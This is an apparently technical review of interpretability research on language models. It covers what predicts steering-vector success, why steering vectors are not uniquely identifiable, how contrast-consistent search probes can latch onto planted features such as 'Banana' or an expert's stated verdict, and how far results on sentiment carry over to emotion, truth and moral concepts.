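Two properties of the training states predicted which behaviours would be easy to steer. The first, which Braun calls directional agreement, is the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector. Suppose two pairs have the differences (3, 4) and (3, -4). Their average is (3, 0), which has a cosine of 0.6 with each difference. Both differences have length 5, but the average has length only 3 because the second coordinates cancel.

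The second property is how well the positive and negative states separate when projected onto the steering vector. Braun measures this with the discriminability index,

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}},$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average projections of the two groups and $s_+$ and $s_-$ their standard deviations. If the averages are 3 and -3 and both standard deviations are 2, $d'$ is 3. With standard deviations of 6, it falls to 1 and the groups overlap heavily. Both properties correlated significantly with larger average effects and with fewer questions moving the wrong way.

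Agreement between pairs may be linked to effect size partly because it affects the length of the steering vector. When pairs disagree, their differences cancel and the vector is shorter, so a strength of 1 pushes the model less. Braun found that a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. A smaller push could explain a smaller average effect, but it is a poor explanation for answers that move the wrong way, since weakening a push doesn't normally reverse its effect.

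These ratios also allow a rough comparison with sentiment. If the average is weighted by the length of each difference, a ratio of two means an average cosine of about 0.5 between the differences and the steering vector, and a ratio of four means about 0.25. Du and colleagues found cosines of 0.41 to 0.55 between single sentiment differences and their shared direction. That would put sentiment near Braun's most steerable behaviours, but the comparison is only tentative because the models and texts differ.

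### How strongly separation predicts success

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, repeated this kind of analysis on six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets, of which 26 concern personality, five truthfulness and seven safety. They define steerability as the slope of the average logit difference against the steering strength. Their main predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio,

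$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^-)},$$

in which the numerator is the squared length of the steering vector, and the denominator adds up the variance within the positive and negative states over all dimensions. The table shows the range of correlations with steerability across the six models.

| Measure | What it describes | Correlation (Pearson) |
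|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Distance between the groups relative to the spread within them | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Mean alignment | Average cosine between each difference and the steering vector | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Manifold capacity | How easily a plane separates the groups after random projection to fewer dimensions | 0.47 to 0.76 |
| Intrinsic dimension | Number of dimensions the differences effectively occupy | 0.16 to 0.39 |

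With all the models combined, the correlation between SNR and steerability is 0.76, so SNR accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability. It is a useful but incomplete guide to which vectors are worth trying. The correlation is still 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer.

Bhattarai and Alhanai call SNR the best predictor, but mean alignment (Braun's directional agreement) does about as well. When they correlate ranks instead of values, mean alignment has a slightly higher correlation than SNR in all six models. The agreement between the studies matters more than the choice between these two measures.

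The dose is a problem here too, because a longer vector moves the state further at the same strength. This tends to make the slope steeper, and the vector's length is also part of SNR. Bhattarai and Alhanai partly address this by testing the squared length alone on the personality datasets. The full SNR predicted steerability better in five of the six models, so the spread within the groups seems to matter as well. A cleaner test would scale all vectors to the same length before steering.

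To help explain why separation predicts success, a simulation used artificial states built from a known target direction and many background features. SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched the true direction. Its correlation with the number of active background features was weaker, at -0.33. A low SNR may therefore mean that the estimated vector is mostly noise. The simulation assumes that the concept is a single direction, so it can't show whether this is true in a real model.

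### A request for a review and a review

A third study, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026), does include sentiment. In its example of a contrast pair, the positive prompt is "Write an enthusiastic review of a product you loved," and the negative prompt asks for a negative review of a product the writer disliked.

Both prompts ask for a product review, so that shared request should mostly cancel in the difference, leaving a difference between two requests. "Write a negative review" doesn't express an opinion the way "This movie was great" does, since even a satisfied customer might write it to practise writing. The two prompts also aren't exact opposites, because the first asks for enthusiasm while the second specifies a verdict but not how strongly the writer should feel.

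The sentiment of a text can also conflict with the sentiment of the reply it requests. In the invented prompt "I loved this blender. Write a negative review of it.", the user's opinion is positive but the requested review is negative. A vector that represents the sentiment of the text should give the first sentence a positive score, while one that represents the requested tone should give a negative score by the end of the prompt. The published example doesn't show which of the two a vector represents, because "loved" accompanies the request for enthusiasm and "disliked" accompanies the request for a negative review. The requested tone may be more useful for steering, but it isn't what Tigges and colleagues tried to find above adjectives in film reviews.

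Braun's thesis offers some evidence that this choice matters, though for assistant behaviours instead of sentiment. He made vectors from seven types of prompt. Some end with an answer that shows the behaviour or its opposite. The others only instruct the model to show it, give examples, or do both, and for these he recorded the model's state just before the answer. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper on the same experiments, reports cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.86 between vectors made from the same questions but different prompt types. No type clearly steered better than the others.

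Instructions did make the vectors much more consistent. For most behaviours, when the prompts had an instruction and no answer, vectors from only 10 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. With answers alone, most behaviours needed about 150 pairs to reach that level. This is probably partly because the same instruction comes before every question, so its wording adds the same difference to every pair. Directional agreement can therefore help predict which behaviours are steerable, but it does not show which way of writing the prompts is best.

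### Different vectors with similar effects

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that behaviour alone can't determine a unique steering vector. For a small push, the model's logits $o$ change approximately linearly:

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v.$$

$J$, the Jacobian, is a matrix that gives the rate at which each logit changes with each entry of the state. Suppose that some nonzero vector $v_0$ has no effect on any logit, so that $J v_0 = 0$. Then

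$$J(v + v_0) = Jv,$$

and $v$ and $v + v_0$ steer the model identically. The same holds for every multiple of $v_0$, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect. The set of all such $v_0$ is the null space of $J$.

In the invented model, which weights the two coordinates by -1 and 0.5, adding either (-6, 0) or (0, 12) raises the logit difference by 6. The two vectors are perpendicular, and the second changes only the coordinate that the model barely uses to tell the reviews apart. A researcher who saw only the answers could not tell which vector represents sentiment.

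For a real model, the argument depends on how large the null space is. A language model has far more logits than entries in its state, so no direction has to have exactly zero effect. The null space also has to be shared by all prompts, since $J$ changes from one prompt to the next. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate its size from 200 prompts by counting the directions along which the model's states vary noticeably. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose state has 4,096 entries, they count about 60 at each of three layers. They conclude that about 94% of the dimensions have no effect on the output, although their formula gives almost 99%.

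This estimate measures the wrong property, because a direction along which the states never vary can still change the output if someone moves the states along it, as the dormant directions of Makelov and colleagues do. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't verify that the directions along which the states don't vary are the same as those that don't affect the output.

Their experiments test for similar behaviour more directly. For each of five traits, including sentiment, they computed a difference-of-means vector from 50 contrast pairs and used it to steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at a middle layer. They changed the vector, steered again, and compared the two sets of texts using Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the texts average 0.70 and 0.68 on sentiment with a standard deviation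 of 0.2, $d$ is 0.1. They treat the two sets as equivalent if the absolute value of $d$ is below 0.2. The table gives the results for sentiment.

| Comparison with the original sentiment vector | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a random perpendicular vector, 5 tries | 0.083 | 0.206 |
| Adding a random perpendicular vector, 10 tries | 0.104 | 0.150 |
| Adding a random perpendicular vector, 50 tries | 0.265 | 0.291 |
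| Using a vector from PCA instead | 0.191 | 0.005 |

Sentiment fits Venkatesh and Kurapath's conclusion less well than most of the other traits do. In the largest test, the results for both models exceed the threshold of 0.2. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe these results as slightly elevated but still a small effect.

The perpendicular vectors in these tests have length one, but the paper doesn't report the length of the sentiment vector. If that length were 10, adding a perpendicular vector would turn the sentiment vector by less than 6 degrees, and similar texts would not be surprising.

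In a separate test on the logits, the perpendicular vector was as long as the steering vector, so their sum pointed 45 degrees away from the steering vector. For sentiment in Qwen, steering changed the logits by a distance of 67.6, and adding the perpendicular vector changed them by another 62.8. In Llama, the distances were 87.7 and 61.8. A vector in the null space would not have changed the logits. The logits therefore differ clearly between the two interventions, even if a sentiment classifier gives their texts similar scores.

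Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this second change is smaller than the distance between steering with the original vector and steering with a random one of the same length, but simple geometry predicts this. The distance between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 1.41 times the length of either. If the logits responded equally to every direction, the ratio of the second change to that distance would be 1/1.41, or 0.71. The ratios for Qwen's five traits lie between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's are lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, as one would expect if the steering vector moves the logits more than a random vector does.

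The PCA result for Llama looks more striking, because the PCA vector and the difference of means point about 123 degrees apart (cosine -0.54) but lead to similar sentiment scores. Either both vectors steer sentiment in different ways, or neither had much effect at the strength used. The comparison is only between the two sets of steered texts, so it can't show which explanation is right.

Braun's prompt types give better evidence that quite different vectors can have similar average effects, though this does not make the vectors equivalent. The vectors' success was highly correlated across behaviours, often above 0.8, but much less consistent across individual questions, where some pairs of vectors were negatively correlated.

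The general argument still holds when the only evidence is a sentiment score, because one number per text can't determine a vector with thousands of entries. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that steering can work and object only to treating its success as proof that the vector represents the concept. A difference-of-means vector has some independent support, because the model's states on positive and negative texts determine its direction before any steering.

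### What a sentiment score misses

Similar scores are also less informative if the classifier detects only part of what changed. Venkatesh and Kurapath scored sentiment with a classifier trained on Twitter posts. A sentiment classifier may respond to a few pleasant words, even when the text as a whole expresses no approval. A single "Wonderful" at the end of a short review, for example, easily misled Donnelly and Roegiest's classifier.

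Suppose a researcher steers a model towards positive sentiment as it continues the prompt "The hotel is next to the station and". The table lists four invented continuations.

| Continuation | Pleasant words | Fluent | About the hotel | Approves of the hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the staff found us a quiet room at midnight." | Almost none | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "wonderful great love wonderful great love" | Many | No | No | No |
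| "I love my wonderful new phone." | Several | Yes | No | No |
| "the wonderful smell of drains greets every guest." | One | Yes | Yes | No |

A classifier that mostly counted pleasant words would give the first continuation the lowest score, even though it is the only one in which steering worked as the researcher intended.

Fluency should be measured separately, commonly with perplexity, which shows how unlikely the text is according to a second, unsteered model. Perplexity can miss repetition, because after several repetitions of "great" the model assigns a high probability to another, so it helps to count repeated phrases too. People or another model can judge whether the continuation still fits the prompt's topic, without being shown the intended sentiment.

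These scores are most informative when measured over a range of steering strengths. A larger $\alpha$ usually changes sentiment more but also damages the text more, so a method can appear better simply because it used a larger $\alpha$. Comparing methods at the same level of fluency avoids this. Unsteered text provides the baseline, and steering with a random vector of the same length shows how much of the change comes from disturbing the model at all.

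The studies that predict steering success provide little evidence about the quality of generated text. Bhattarai and Alhanai score only the logits of answer options, citing earlier work in which such scores generally agreed with open-ended text. They didn't test fluency, and they warn that better separation might improve steering while making the text worse. Braun and colleagues also score answer logits. They recommend testing steered models on general benchmarks such as MMLU, because earlier work found that steering modestly reduced performance on other tasks. For a sentiment vector, such tests should include factual questions about things people dislike. A model steered towards praise might describe a dangerous product as safe, and a sentiment classifier would count that as a success.

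## A search for knowledge tested on movie reviews

To compute a difference of means or a steering vector, someone first has to label texts as positive or negative. People can easily label reviews, but they can't label claims they are unable to check. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. CCS trains a probe to answer yes-or-no questions from a model's internal states. It aims to recover knowledge represented in the model even when the model's output is false. Two of the ten datasets they tested it on are sentiment datasets, IMDb and a set of Amazon product reviews.

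### The same review with two answers

The contrast pairs here differ from those in earlier sections. The two texts in each pair contain the same review and differ only in the answer at the end. For example, the question is whether the sentiment of "I loved this movie." is positive or negative, and the answer given is "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other. CCS searches the state at the last token for the difference between the right answer and the wrong one.

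The two states also differ because they come after different words. To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues take all the states that follow "positive" and subtract their average from each, then do the same for the states that follow "negative".

A small invented model shows what is left. Let $s$ be 1 for a positive review and -1 for a negative one, and let $t$ be 1 if the added answer is "positive" and -1 if it is "negative". Suppose the state is

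$$h = s\,a + t\,c + st\,m,$$

where $a$, $c$ and $m$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The product $st$ is 1 when the answer fits the review and -1 when it doesn't. If half the reviews are positive, the two averages are $c$ and $-c$, and subtracting them leaves $s\,a + st\,m$.

A probe that reads $a$ gives both versions of a review the same score, because the review text is the same in both. CCS is supposed to find a probe that reads $m$, which gives the two versions opposite scores.

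The calculation depends on the reviews being balanced. If 90% of them were positive, the average of $s$ would be 0.8, and after normalisation a positive review would score only 0.2 and -0.2 along $m$, too little for a confident answer. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that imbalance can make CCS fail in practice, and notes that Burns and colleagues balanced all their training sets. Balancing a dataset requires labels, so the method is not fully unsupervised.

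### The loss, worked for one review

The probe is $p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde{h}(x) + b)$, where $\tilde{h}$ is the normalised state and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a score into a probability. Let $x^+$ be the version that ends in "positive" and $x^-$ the one that ends in "negative". Training minimises the average over all reviews of

$$L = \bigl[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\bigr]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

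The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second, the confidence loss, penalises a probe that gives both versions a probability near one half. The review is classified as positive if the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ is above 0.5. The table shows these calculations for five possible probes and one review.

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Averaged prediction |
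|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | 0.50 |

The first two probes have the same loss and give opposite verdicts, so the loss can't determine which end of the direction means "positive". Burns and colleagues score both readings on the test set and report the better one. They also suggest a way to identify the ends without labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides, one of them is false, so a sentence that asserts both is also false. The side where that sentence falls is the false side.

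### Accuracy on reviews and on harder questions

Burns and colleagues tested six models and left one, T0, out of the averages because its training had included most of the datasets. Averaged over the other five, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with the threshold adjusted to split the answers evenly between the two options, gave 67.2%. Logistic regression trained on labels gave 83.7%, which they treat as the ceiling.

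Sentiment is among the tasks where CCS works best. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS 30 times per dataset on layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, changing only the random starting values. The table gives the average accuracy at the answer token and the standard deviation over the 30 runs.

| Dataset | Question | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
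| Cities | Is this statement about a city true? | 99% | 0 |
| Amazon | Is the product review positive? | 93% | 0 |
| IMDb | Is the film review positive? | 87% | 0 |
| SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 71% | 14 |
| COPA | Which cause or effect is more plausible? | 59% | 6 |
| RTE | Does one text imply another? | 54% | 6 |

On both sets of reviews, every run gives nearly the same accuracy. On SNLI, the result depends heavily on where training starts, and on RTE the probe is barely better than guessing. Testing only on reviews would not reveal either problem.

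Even the high scores should be compared with a higher baseline than 50%. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, found that untrained probes with random weights averaged about 75% on some of the easier datasets. On a test set of 400, choosing the better of the two readings would add only about two points to guessing, so most of the gain over 50% must come from the states themselves. If right and wrong answers form two well-separated groups, many random directions will partly separate them.

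### Why any feature of the reviews can satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy the consistency requirement. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies it. Let $h(q)$ be any such property of review $q$, coded as 0 or 1, such as whether the review mentions a dog. Define a probe by

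$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q).$$

The two values always add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss are at their minimum of zero. The averaged prediction is $h(q)$, and the probe sorts the reviews by whether they mention a dog.

Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem starts with any probe and any property. Wherever the probe's prediction differs from the property, the theorem replaces both of the probe's probabilities with one minus their value. For example, (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8), which reverses the prediction. With the corrected confidence loss they use, which treats values near 0 and near 1 alike, both pairs have a loss of 0.02. The new probe therefore matches the chosen property on every review, with the same loss as the original probe.

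Neither theorem shows that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can express it. In the invented model, a linear probe could sort reviews by whether they mention a dog only if the state had a direction for the product of "mentions a dog" and $t$. But when a dataset has fewer pairs than the state has dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit any assignment of verdicts to the training reviews. This would explain another of Roger's results, that a trained probe's loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.20, the loss from always answering 0.4.

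The theorems establish that a low loss is not evidence of knowledge. The feature the probe picks up depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure.

### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding features to the text. They mainly used Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, reading its states at layer 30 of 80. They also used T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions. They ran each method 50 times and compared CCS with 2-means clustering and PCA, both applied to the differences between the two states of each pair.

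In the simplest test, they added "Banana" to the end of half the IMDb prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the other half. In another, they put a character's verdict between the review and the question. They introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her verdict as positive or negative, again at random. A third test used DBpedia, a collection of short texts to sort by topic. Here Alice gives no opinion on the text being classified, but the worked examples show her refusing to say "company" because she dislikes capitalism. The table gives the results for Chinchilla.

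| Planted feature | Data | Accuracy on the intended label | Accuracy on the planted feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | IMDb | High for all three methods | |
| "Banana" or "Shed" | IMDb | 50% for all three | High for PCA and 2-means; 100% in many CCS runs |
| Alice's stated verdict | IMDb | Low for all three | High for all three |
| Alice's refusal to say "company" | DBpedia, companies only | High for PCA and 2-means, and in about half the CCS runs | High in almost half the CCS runs |

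The states still encoded the review's sentiment. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all the experiments, and plots of the states show positive and negative reviews forming smaller groups within the larger groups set by Alice's verdict. The unsupervised methods did not find the sentiment because the states varied more with Alice's verdict.

The invented model shows why a feature's size matters. Suppose the answer's fit with the review moves the state by 1 along $m$, while the combination of the planted word and the answer moves it by 3 along another direction. A probe of length one along $m$ gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, for a loss of 0.072. Along the other direction, it gives 0.95 and 0.05, for a loss of 0.002. Training can reduce the first loss by making the probe longer, but the more prominent feature starts with a lower loss.

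"Banana" and "Shed" are especially prominent because they come last and the probe reads the state at the last token. On DBpedia, the same words disrupted PCA and 2-means much less because the right answer was the more prominent feature there. The planted words also had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL. Alice's opinion disrupted the probes on this model only after she repeated it several times, whereas one mention was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B.

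The Alice result has more than one explanation. Farquhar and colleagues mention that the probe might detect only whether the word "positive" or "negative" is the same in both places, without any representation of what Alice believes. The prompt also says that everyone copies her, so her verdict is a sensible prediction of the next word. A probe that tracked the expected answer would match her opinion too, and the experiment can't distinguish it from one that tracked the opinion itself.

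### Three things that coincide on a plain review

When "I loved this movie." is followed by "positive", the answer matches the review's tone. The model presumably also takes that answer to be right, and the answer's fit with the review is probably the most prominent difference between the two versions once normalisation has removed the effect of the answer words themselves. A probe that detected any one of these properties would classify plain reviews equally well, so high accuracy on IMDb can't show which of them CCS found.

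Sentiment is a poor test here because the right answer to "Is this review positive?" depends only on what the text expresses, so a model can answer without knowing anything about the film. The same property makes sentiment convenient elsewhere. A factual claim can be worded confidently and still be false, whereas the correct label for a review is just its overall sentiment.

The planted features separate prominence from the other two, and in these tests the unsupervised methods mostly followed prominence. On the unmodified DBpedia texts, T5-11B's states contained enough information for logistic regression to solve the task, but all the unsupervised methods scored about 50%, apparently because that information wasn't prominent enough for them to find.

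In another test, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the instructions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Chinchilla's probes were more accurate when the researchers prompted the model for literal, carefully researched answers. If the probes simply detected what the model knew, this instruction should have made little difference.

### What the method's defenders can answer

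The best evidence for CCS is that its probes transfer between tasks. Burns and colleagues trained probes on Amazon reviews and tested them on the other tasks, with an average accuracy of 71.8%, slightly above the 71.2% for training and testing on the same dataset. A quirk of the Amazon reviews couldn't produce this result, because the other datasets wouldn't share it. The probes seem to detect something common to many tasks about whether an answer fits its question. They could still be detecting the answer most people would give, which is nearly always the correct one on these datasets.

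Another test used a prefix of absurdly wrong answers to try to mislead the models. In UnifiedQA, a model trained for question answering, direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. A prefix of correct answers had much the same effect, so the wrong answers may have just confused the model, although the results look as if it kept its knowledge while giving false outputs.

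Roger found at least 20 perpendicular directions with similar accuracy, and argued that this makes it hard to say which one holds the model's beliefs. In a comment on the post, one of the developers of CCS replied that they had never claimed to find a unique direction. If all 20 sort statements into the same two groups, he considers them equivalent for his purposes. He also pointed out that going from 75% accuracy with random probes to 95% with CCS removes four fifths of the errors.

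This is a good defence of CCS as a way of sorting statements without labels, but it doesn't help with the planted features, where the groups themselves are wrong. Real datasets contain patterns that their makers haven't noticed, even if nobody adds "Banana" to real prompts, and a user without labels couldn't tell that the probe had found one. Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist in better methods, because representing what many different people believe helps a model predict human writing, and those beliefs would be just as consistent as the model's own.

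### What newer work adds

Schouten and Bloem tested each term of the CCS loss separately. On IMDb, the full loss gives 87%, the confidence term alone 81%, and the consistency term alone 60%. On Amazon, the confidence term alone matches the full loss at 94%. The consistency term, which was supposed to single out truth, therefore contributes little on sentiment beyond making the results steadier. The confidence term steers the probe towards directions in which the states vary a lot. This fits what Farquhar and colleagues saw, and also an earlier result from Burns and colleagues, in which PCA on the differences averaged 70.1%, only 1.1 points below CCS.

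Schouten and Bloem's replacement for CCS finds a direction along which the two states of a pair cancel when added, relative to how much the states vary along it. This problem has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on random starting values. On IMDb the method matches CCS at 87%. A planted word would also satisfy the new criterion, since its scores for the two versions cancel too. They report that the datasets on which CCS is unreliable fail to isolate a single contrasting feature. The new method has the advantage of ranking several directions at once, so a user could at least see that there is more than one candidate, though choosing between them would still take other evidence.

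Label-free targets can also fail because a model can be confidently wrong, especially about common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes to predict how much a model's answers vary in meaning, and found that they didn't separate correct answers from incorrect ones, whereas probes trained on correctness labels did. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) extends CCS with new measures of robustness but still describes the probe's output as the model's internal estimate of truth. The experiments with planted features are a reason to check that interpretation on each new dataset.

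### Reading an answer and changing it

All of these experiments read the model's states without changing them while it runs. In one of them, the state contained information that the model's output at the same position hardly used. Burns and colleagues put the answer word in the middle of the prompt and read the state at the last token in DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words. CCS classified 93.7% of Amazon reviews correctly, compared with 71.6% for a classifier based on the model's output at that token.

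A direction that classifies states well can be the wrong one to move them along. Schouten and Bloem explain this geometrically. Suppose the concept moves a state along $(1, 0)$ and an unrelated feature moves it along $(1, 1)$. The best classifier uses the direction $(1, -1)$, because the unrelated feature doesn't change a state's score along it. But adding $(1, -1)$ to a state is the same as adding $2 \cdot (1, 0)$ and subtracting $(1, 1)$, so it also changes the unrelated feature.

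Removing a CCS direction would be an equally poor test of whether a model needs the concept. When Roger removed it from UnifiedQA's recorded states and trained a new probe on what remained, accuracy fell from 92% to 91%. Removing the difference of means between true and false statements reduced accuracy to about 50%. The developer who replied to him agreed that the basic form of CCS is unsuited to ablation.

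## How far results on sentiment carry over to other concepts

CCS labelled film reviews well but did little better than guessing at identifying whether one text implies another. A method's success on sentiment can therefore come partly from sentiment itself, which has two poles and labels that people agree on. Single words such as "dreadful" often reveal a text's sentiment. The answer that researchers score, such as "terrible", is also close in meaning to the word that prompted it. Misrepresenting a review's sentiment also gives a model no advantage.

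The table gives a rough judgement of how far other concepts share these properties.

| Concept | Two poles | Cue in single words | Agreed labels | Answer close to the cue | No reason to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emotion | No | Often | Partly | Sometimes | Mostly |
| Truth | Yes | No | For checkable claims | No | Not always |
| Moral judgement | In the verdict, not the reasons | Often | Partly | Sometimes | Mostly |
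| Political perspective | Roughly | Often | Partly | No | Not always |
| Deception | Partly | No | Hard to obtain | No | No |

### More than two poles

Emotion is the closest relative of sentiment in the table. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied it in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, then averaged its states over each story from the 50th token on. The vector for emotion $e$ is the average for its stories minus the average over all emotions,

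$$v_e = \mu_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171}\mu_k.$$

They also removed the directions along which the states varied most on emotionally neutral text. With only two emotions, the formula would give two opposite vectors, each half the difference between the means, so a single direction would be enough, whereas the vectors for 171 emotions can spread over many dimensions.

Valence is the largest axis of variation among the emotion vectors, but it accounts for only 26% of the variance. Positions along it correlate at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, across the 45 emotions that an earlier human study also covered. The second axis accounts for another 15% and correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, or intensity. A method that recovered only the first axis would pass a sentiment test but would have trouble telling fear from anger, since both are unpleasant.

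Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, also found a space with several dimensions, this time in open models. They used neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions to find the main axes along which the models' states varied. They interpret the first four as valence, dominance (a sense of control), approach or avoidance, and arousal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the order of the emotions along the first three axes changes little from layer to layer, with average rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.87.

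The evidence for the names of the axes is weaker than the evidence that the axes are stable. The paper reports that happiness and fear lie towards opposite ends of all four axes, so each axis could partly reflect valence. Linear probes in this space also averaged only 39% to 47% accuracy on human-written texts, depending on the model and on whether the texts were in English. That is above chance, but sentiment probes reach about 90% on reviews. Some of this gap is expected, because a guess among several emotions is right less often than a guess between two labels.

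Negation shows the same difference between the concepts. In GPT-2 small, the sentiment score of a negated word usually changed sign. When Sofroniew and colleagues compared users who were "feeling" an emotion with users who were "not feeling" it, the score for the negated emotion fell to about zero in the later layers. Both results make sense, because "not good" is a complaint in a review, but a person who isn't happy may be calm or bored. A test that required negation to reverse the score would therefore reject a good emotion vector.

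Moral verdicts have two poles, but people can reach the same verdict for different reasons. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* covers 13 open models and six moral systems, such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each system has its own direction within a shared space of a few dimensions, but the directions can partly replace one another in interventions, more easily for some targets than for others. A researcher who tested only the utilitarian direction could therefore wrongly conclude that its effect on the model's moral judgements was specific to utilitarianism.

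Other studies do find separate directions with distinct effects. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, distinguishes the style of a moral argument (rules or consequences) from its verdict (permitted or prohibited). In three instruction-tuned models, the two have separate directions, and interventions along them have distinct effects. The style direction carried over between benchmarks, but on new phrasings it only modestly outperformed baselines that use words alone. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the moral foundations, broad categories of moral concern from psychology, have distinct directions and that intervening on these directions changes moral behaviour.

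Kim, Evans and Schein reported in 2025 that political perspective also has linear structure, which suggests that these methods can work on at least some concepts other than sentiment. But the left-to-right political scale has two ends, much like sentiment, so this result is weaker evidence about concepts that have no such scale.

### When no single word gives the answer away

In a template review, an adjective states the sentiment. Sofroniew and colleagues tested their emotion vectors on prompts where the emotion has to be inferred from other details. In one, a user says "I feel really great right now" after taking Tylenol for pain, and the two versions differ only in the dose, 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. The early layers show no clear difference between the versions. In the later layers, the larger dose raises the score for "terrified", even though the emotion words are the same.

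Sentiment researchers could write pairs of sentences that express opposite opinions without using pleasant or unpleasant words, such as "The battery lasts twenty hours" and "The battery lasts twenty minutes" in laptop reviews. A direction that passed a test on such pairs would have to reflect more than the sentiment of individual words.

Whether a factual statement is true nearly always depends on more than its individual words. "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is in Peru" differ in one word, but neither country's name is true or false by itself, so a model needs information about where Lyon is to tell which statement is true. Model size may matter more for truth than for sentiment, which GPT-2 small can already handle in templates. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2024) found that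 linear structure for truth becomes clearer as models grow. A method may be sound even if it fails to find truth in a small model, because the model may not have a clear truth direction.

Negation causes more trouble for truth than for emotion. Suppose that a model's state has two numbers. The first is 3 if the city is in the country and -3 if it isn't. The second is 1 if the whole sentence is true and -1 if it is false. The table compares two difference-of-means directions, one calculated from only the two statements without "not" and the other from all four.

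| Statement | State | Score, trained without negation | Score, trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lyon is in France." (true) | (3, 1) | 3.2 | 1 |
| "Lyon is in Peru." (false) | (-3, -1) | -3.2 | -1 |
| "Lyon is not in Peru." (true) | (-3, 1) | -2.5 | 1 |
| "Lyon is not in France." (false) | (3, -1) | 2.5 | -1 |

The first direction correctly classifies every statement of the kind it was trained on and misclassifies every negated one. It mostly measures whether the two places in a statement belong together, which matches truth only when the statement isn't negated. Training on all four statements cancels this signal and leaves the one for truth.

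This repair works only if the state contains something like the second number. If it contained only two facts, whether the places match and whether the sentence has a "not", no single direction could sort all four statements correctly. The template reviews contain no negation, so a method could have this fault and still score perfectly on them.

A cue word can also mislead researchers about what a component responds to. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) examined features from sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. They first looked for features that respond more to the difference between two versions of a moral prompt than to the difference between two versions of a neutral prompt. The moral prompts ended in "is morally", and the neutral ones in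 phrases such as "is typically".

They then swapped the prompts' last words and measured 91 of these features in Llama-3.2-1B. The average activation on moral prompts fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when the last word became "typically". On neutral prompts it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when the last word became "morally", so the supposedly moral features mostly detected the word "morally".

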